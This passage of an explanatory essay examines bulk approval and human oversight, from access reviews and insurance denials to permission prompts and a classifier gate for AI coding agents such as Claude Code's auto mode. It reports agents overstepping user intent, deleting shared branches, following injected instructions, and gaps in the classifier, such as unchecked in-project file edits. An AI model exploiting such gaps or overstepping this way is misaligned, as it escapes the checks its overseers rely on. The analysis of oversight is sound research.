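The students' task also differed from real reviews in that half of their permissions were unneeded. Even with nothing preselected, they revoked about 10% of the needed ones. Had the reviewers at Groll's company done the same, they would have revoked at least eight times as many permissions as they did. Real managers were either much less willing to revoke or much better informed about their staff. Baumer and colleagues suggest that managers are reluctant because a wrong revocation soon becomes obvious and the manager alone is responsible for it,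 while a wrong approval stays hidden and earlier approvers share the blame.

### The "select all" button

Some companies try to prevent mass approval by making it tedious. SecurityWeek describes firms that give managers a convenient interface but disable "select all", though it reports no measurements. The experiment by Baumer and colleagues didn't include a "select all" button, but it did test preselecting "keep", which leaves the list in the same state. Preselection saved about seven minutes with no reliable loss of accuracy, but the participants were students who had no other work waiting and knew they were in a study.

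That isn't enough evidence to decide whether to keep the "select all" button. A controlled test would give the button to some managers but not others, and add permissions known to be unneeded to both groups' lists. It should also record what managers without the button do, because they can still approve every row without reading it. One specialist interviewed by Baumer and colleagues had required reviewers to write a note on each permission, and a reviewer typed question marks in every box.

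### One odd item on a uniform list

Suppose a manager is reviewing 50 employees' access to a customer database, and one of them moved to another department last month. If the screen shows only names, the rows look alike, but if it also shows departments, the manager may notice the employee who moved and can safely approve the other 49 together. The information on the screen matters more here than the number of clicks. Cigna's doctors had a worse version of this problem, because the facts that could make one claim different were in a file they didn't open.

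The specialists Baumer and colleagues interviewed expected grouping to help reviewers spot exceptional cases if the groups were meaningful and the exceptions clearly marked. They may be right, but the experiment tested only defaults, not grouping.

Groll proposes software that looks for odd approvals after a review. It builds a model of each reviewer from that person's decisions, then uses the models of all the other reviewers to predict whether they would have kept a given permission. If too few models predict approval, the software marks the decision as suspicious with a coloured border in a grid of employees and permissions. The first version was of little use because it predicted approval for almost everything. The reviewers whose decisions were used to build the models had kept 93.9% of permissions, and many models were applied to departments or systems that their reviewers had never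 dealt with. Groll and colleagues then gave more weight to models based on similar decisions.

This method can find an approval that other reviewers would not have given, but it misses mistakes that everyone makes. If managers throughout the company approve unneeded access to an old database, their models will give matching results and the grid will show nothing unusual.

### When a bulk action is sound

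A bulk action is reasonable if the items are alike in every respect that should affect the decision. Someone who leaves a company no longer needs any of her permissions, so a manager can revoke them all with one click. Whether a blood test was necessary can depend on the patient's history, so a thousand claims for the same test may differ in ways that should affect the decision, even if they look alike.

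Mistakes must also be easy to reverse, and somebody must have a reason to report them. An employee who wrongly loses access to a program will probably complain the same day, and the company can restore it in minutes, but one who wrongly keeps access has no reason to report it. Mistakes in bulk revocation are therefore easier to correct than mistakes in bulk approval, unless they interrupt something critical, such as a hospital's access to patient records. A denied insurance claim can be reversed, but the patient in ProPublica's report needed two appeals and seven months.

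Finally, somebody should examine a random sample of the items properly, preferably before the action takes effect. Reading all 300,000 of Cigna's denied claims at ten minutes each would take 50,000 hours, but reading 1,500 would take 250. If reviewers found 75 wrong denials in that sample, the 95% confidence interval for the total would be roughly 12,000 to 19,000. Appeals can't show how many denials were wrong, but a sample could, as long as the reviewers were independent of the doctors who had signed.

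As in document review, though, a random sample can easily miss a single dangerous item. For low-value claims, an insurer could accept a small, known error rate and compensate the wrongly denied patients it finds. One wrong approval for access to a payroll system could be very costly, so a reviewer should decide each of those requests separately.

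## Permission prompts from AI coding agents

When a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, the agent may edit code and run shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything the developer's account can. A colleague can spot a bad edit later and reverse it, but a command can delete a database or publish a password without changing the code that colleagues review. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file.

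Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes four ways a coding agent can cause harm. The agent may go further than the user intended, as when one misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate versions of a project's code) on a shared server. It may mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or follow instructions an outsider has hidden in a file. It may also pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic says it doesn't currently see this in practice.

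Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day but gives no average per session. One developer interviewed for Salerno, Gao and colleagues' *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

### One dangerous command in each session

In August 2026 Anthropic replaced most of these prompts with "auto mode" as the default for its individual and team plans. In auto mode, a language-model classifier checks commands in the user's place and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment that used seeded items.

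A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's verdicts on the same commands. The full breakdown follows from the published figures by subtraction:

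| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5% of those it missed. The testers and the classifier missed the same commands more often than chance would predict, so having a person check the classifier's work adds little. The classifier alone stopped 937 commands, and together they would have stopped 943 if either could block a command.

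The number of commands stopped depends heavily on whether the classifier or a person makes the final decision. If the classifier had referred every command it blocked to a person, and people had answered as the testers did, only 137 of the 1,053 commands (13%) would have been stopped. Auto mode sometimes prompts the user after a block, and it returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. People may take a prompt more seriously when it is rare and follows a block, but the study didn't test that.

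### How much of the failure is fatigue?

Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat. *Oversight Has a Capacity* assumed this pattern in its model of a reviewer whose attention declines.

Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the position of the dangerous command or how many testers fell into each group. Chance probably doesn't explain the drop, because even with only 100 testers in the late group, a catch rate of 5% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%. Selection is a more serious concern. If the command appeared after a fixed time, for instance, people who clicked through prompts quickly would have seen more prompts by then, and might have missed the command even if it had come early.

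Even if fatigue caused the entire decline, it explains only a small part of the low catch rate. If every tester had done as well as those who saw the command early, the overall catch rate would have been 17% instead of 13.6%. More than four in five of those who saw it early missed it, before a long run of prompts could have tired them, though some may have already had the habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work.

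### What the testers had at stake

Anthropic had a product to justify, and it chose both the commands and the comparison. It also doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only ten or so, the classifier's 89% would be much less certain than a sample of 1,053 suggests. The testers' skills are unclear. Anthropic calls them professional testers, but they are "developers" in a chart caption that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) copied in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Someone who seldom uses shell commands might read one carefully and still not recognise the danger.

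The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no project of their own at risk, so approving a destructive command there can be sensible. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% of 107 practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Knowing about the evaluation may have made testers more careful, but probably not enough to offset the lack of risk. Developers working on their own code would therefore probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But even if they caught three times as many as the testers did, they would still catch fewer than half as many as the classifier.

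Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. A model graded them and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Because these percentages cover only flagged sessions, the auto mode figure would be lower if the software flagged more harmless sessions in that mode, even if auto mode prevented no harm. Users also chose their own mode, possibly according to the task.

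### The missing false-alarm rate

The experiment gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so it can't show why they missed so much. People become stricter about what they report when targets are rare, as one dangerous prompt in a long session is. A catch rate of 13.6% fits a reviewer with a d-prime of 2 who rejects only about 1 in 1,000 harmless commands. It also fits one with a d-prime of about 0.8 who rejects 3 in 100, the overall rate at which Claude Code users reject prompts. The first reviewer can recognise danger but hardly ever acts on a suspicion, while the second can barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, perhaps because she doesn't read them. A higher reward for catches might help the first reviewer, but the second needs to read the prompts or be shown clearer ones.

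Anthropic published a false-alarm rate for an earlier version of the classifier in its engineering post. The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter errs towards blocking, and a slower step rechecks whatever the filter flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real actions by agents that Anthropic's employees were using. The second comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, so the 95% confidence interval for the 17% runs from about 8% to 30%. Those cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone flagged it later. The sample therefore leaves out cases that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also be more likely to miss.

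If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a classifier that blocks 89% of dangerous commands and 0.4% of harmless ones would produce about four false blocks for every true one. This rate is tolerable because a false block seldom reaches a person, since the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way to do the task.

The study's commands were "clearly dangerous", which may have made them easier for the classifier to catch. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which describes itself as the first independent evaluation, used tasks that deliberately left the extent of the user's permission unclear. It found a miss rate well above 17%, partly because the agent could do damage through file edits, and auto mode doesn't run the classifier on edits inside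 the project folder. Because the test targeted ambiguous cases, it can't give the miss rate in ordinary work, but it does show that the 89% figure depends on the kind of danger. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Why users approve 97% of commands and reject 39% of plans

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the earlier post, and takes this as a sign that many click by reflex. But an approval rate, like a hospital's override rate, proves little on its own. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects only dangerous prompts approves 99.9%. Users who approve 97% reject 30 in 1,000, and at least 29 of those weren't dangerous. Users may have rejected them because the command was unnecessary or they wanted to do something else first. The seeded experiment is much better evidence of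 poor review than the approval rate.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Anthropic contrasts this with a 3% rejection rate for commands, and the difference suggests that people read plans. But a plan describes in ordinary language what to build, and a user may reject it because she prefers another design. A command is usually a small step in work she has already requested, so she should have far fewer reasons to reject it, even if she reads every word.

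Developers' accounts fit this explanation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they step in while an agent works, 65% chose a misunderstood task or wrong direction, and 34% chose a risky or destructive command. A fair comparison of plans and commands would put the same dangerous step in both and count how many people stopped it in each.

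### Permission in advance

Users can also stop the prompts by clicking "don't ask again", writing a rule that always allows certain commands, or starting a session in a mode that bypasses permission checks. In each case, they approve actions in bulk before anyone can check even a sample of them.

According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users, in which case nearly half had given the agent almost unlimited permission, or only of those with a rule, in which case about a quarter had. In addition, 62% of users had either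 used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

No one reviews commands that a standing rule covers. If dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, bypassing review in a quarter of sessions would alone reduce a catch rate of 13.6% to about 10%.

A narrow rule, such as one allowing a code formatter, can be sound because the command does much the same thing each time and the developer can reverse the result. A rule like "allow Python" covers both harmless and destructive programs. Auto mode therefore keeps narrow rules and suspends those broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

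Permission rules can work poorly even when users write them carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The study took them about 11 minutes on average. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. People who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. Among people who first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, the rate was about 20 percentage points lower.

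The rules themselves let few excessive actions through. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and a person approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead when asked about them. Participants who wrote rules had fewer prompts to answer, but they approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything individually. Writing rules may have made people feel protected. But Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

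In a third group, a model approved 8 routine actions and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 excessive ones. This raised the share of excessive actions among the prompts from 39% to 70%, yet participants blocked only 53.9% of the excessive actions. Filtering the queue didn't make these reviewers catch more, but every group had few prompts and frequent problems.

### Older experiments on repeated warnings

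*Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) tested how people get used to computer warnings. Participants responded repeatedly to the same pop-up box, and then the text in one field changed. With the plain version of the box, people who had seen more repetition were a third as likely to respond to the change. That is close to the proportional drop in Anthropic's study, from 17% to 5%. Because the 2014 experiment controlled the amount of repetition, its result makes a real effect of repeated prompts more plausible, though a harmless change of text is different from a dangerous command.

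Researchers also tested dialog box designs meant to hold attention. Delaying the moment when people could dismiss the box increased the share who responded. Two designs made people interact with the field that changed, and more repetition didn't reduce the share who responded to these. A coding agent could make the developer select the folder that a command will delete. With hundreds of prompts a day, however, this would give developers another reason to turn the prompts off.

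People can become habituated to permission warnings even when they see only a few a day. In a field experiment reported in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) asked students to install and rate phone apps every weekday for three weeks. They told the students to refuse any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and tested them on the list first. The 102 students who stayed in the experiment saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average, but they still followed the warnings substantially less over the three weeks. The decline was much smaller among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

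The rarity of risky permissions can't easily explain this decline, because at least one of the first three apps each day had one. Boredom with the study can't fully explain it either, since both groups did the same work. The decline is therefore some of the best evidence for alert fatigue in the narrow sense, at least for warnings that always look alike. In a related laboratory experiment, people looked at the warnings somewhat more after a night's rest, but this recovery shrank from day to day, so a break may undo only part of the effect.

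### What a better prompt can do

Some permission prompts don't contain enough information for even a fresh reviewer to catch a problem. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file, then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient and the action are permitted, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains more than the user agreed to share.

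In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether more information helps with requests like this. They assigned 80 volunteers to four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time (seconds) |
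|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 8% | 16 |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% | 39 |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 76% | 14% | 33 |

From the first design to the last, people became more willing to refuse requests and better at telling unsafe ones from harmless ones, with d-prime rising from about 1.3 to 1.8. Most of the gain came from the added facts. People caught more unsafe requests with the last design than with the log, but that difference could be due to chance.

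The better prompts took about twice as long to answer. At 100 prompts a day, 33 seconds each is 55 minutes, compared with 27 minutes for the short description. Few developers would spend that long, so a detailed prompt makes sense mainly if the agent asks much less often.

Even with the short description, participants in this study caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, and Yan's participants also did much better. In both this study and Yan's, harmful or excessive requests were common and the session was short. The better results fit the baggage experiments' findings on rare targets, but the tasks, people and requests also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rarity.

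### Careful readers of code, careless readers of prompts

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one kind of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be chance. Of the developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those unaware of one. This association remained after an adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and face more prompts.

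Wu and colleagues' survey relies on self-reports, and they kept only 203 of 583 responses after screening out careless and automated ones. Approving without reading closely can also be reasonable when the agent works in an isolated copy of the project. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 21% that they approve by default and 34% that they had become less careful over time. If 48% of Anthropic's testers had read the dangerous command carefully and recognised it, the catch rate would have been at least 48%. People probably overestimate how carefully they read, although the testers also had less reason to read carefully than someone at work.

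### Reviewing the code that agents write

Developers usually submit finished code as a pull request, a proposed change that someone else can review before it joins the project. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents in open-source projects. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers hadn't just become more lenient in general.

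Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation, but they had no measure of code quality. The agents received updates during 2025, and if their code improved, reviewers should have approved more of it. The drop in comments is weak evidence of carelessness, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to write. Comments have also become rarer on human-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, the rate of comments had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level on pull requests that used AI, and to 46% on those that did not.

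A pull request may also get no review at all. In the same repositories, about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use had a formal review by another person, and the typical rate for those with AI was about 8 points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in its open-source sample, most pull requests written by a person with an AI closed without an explicit review, possibly because the tasks were easy.

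The code that does get reviewed seems to take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. He and colleagues named the resulting problem in the title of their July 2026 study of one company's "2x mandate", *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up. None of these figures is the share of faults that reviewers catch, which a project could measure by planting known faults in a few AI-written changes.

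Anthropic's staff face the same task with the company's own agents, since auto mode is the default for all internal use of Claude Code. The company describes three harmful actions that the classifier stopped during internal use, including one that would have shut down hundreds of processors that were training AI models. Three successes aren't enough to calculate a catch rate, and Anthropic's two posts don't report how many alerts about these agents its staff reviewed or how many real problems they dismissed.
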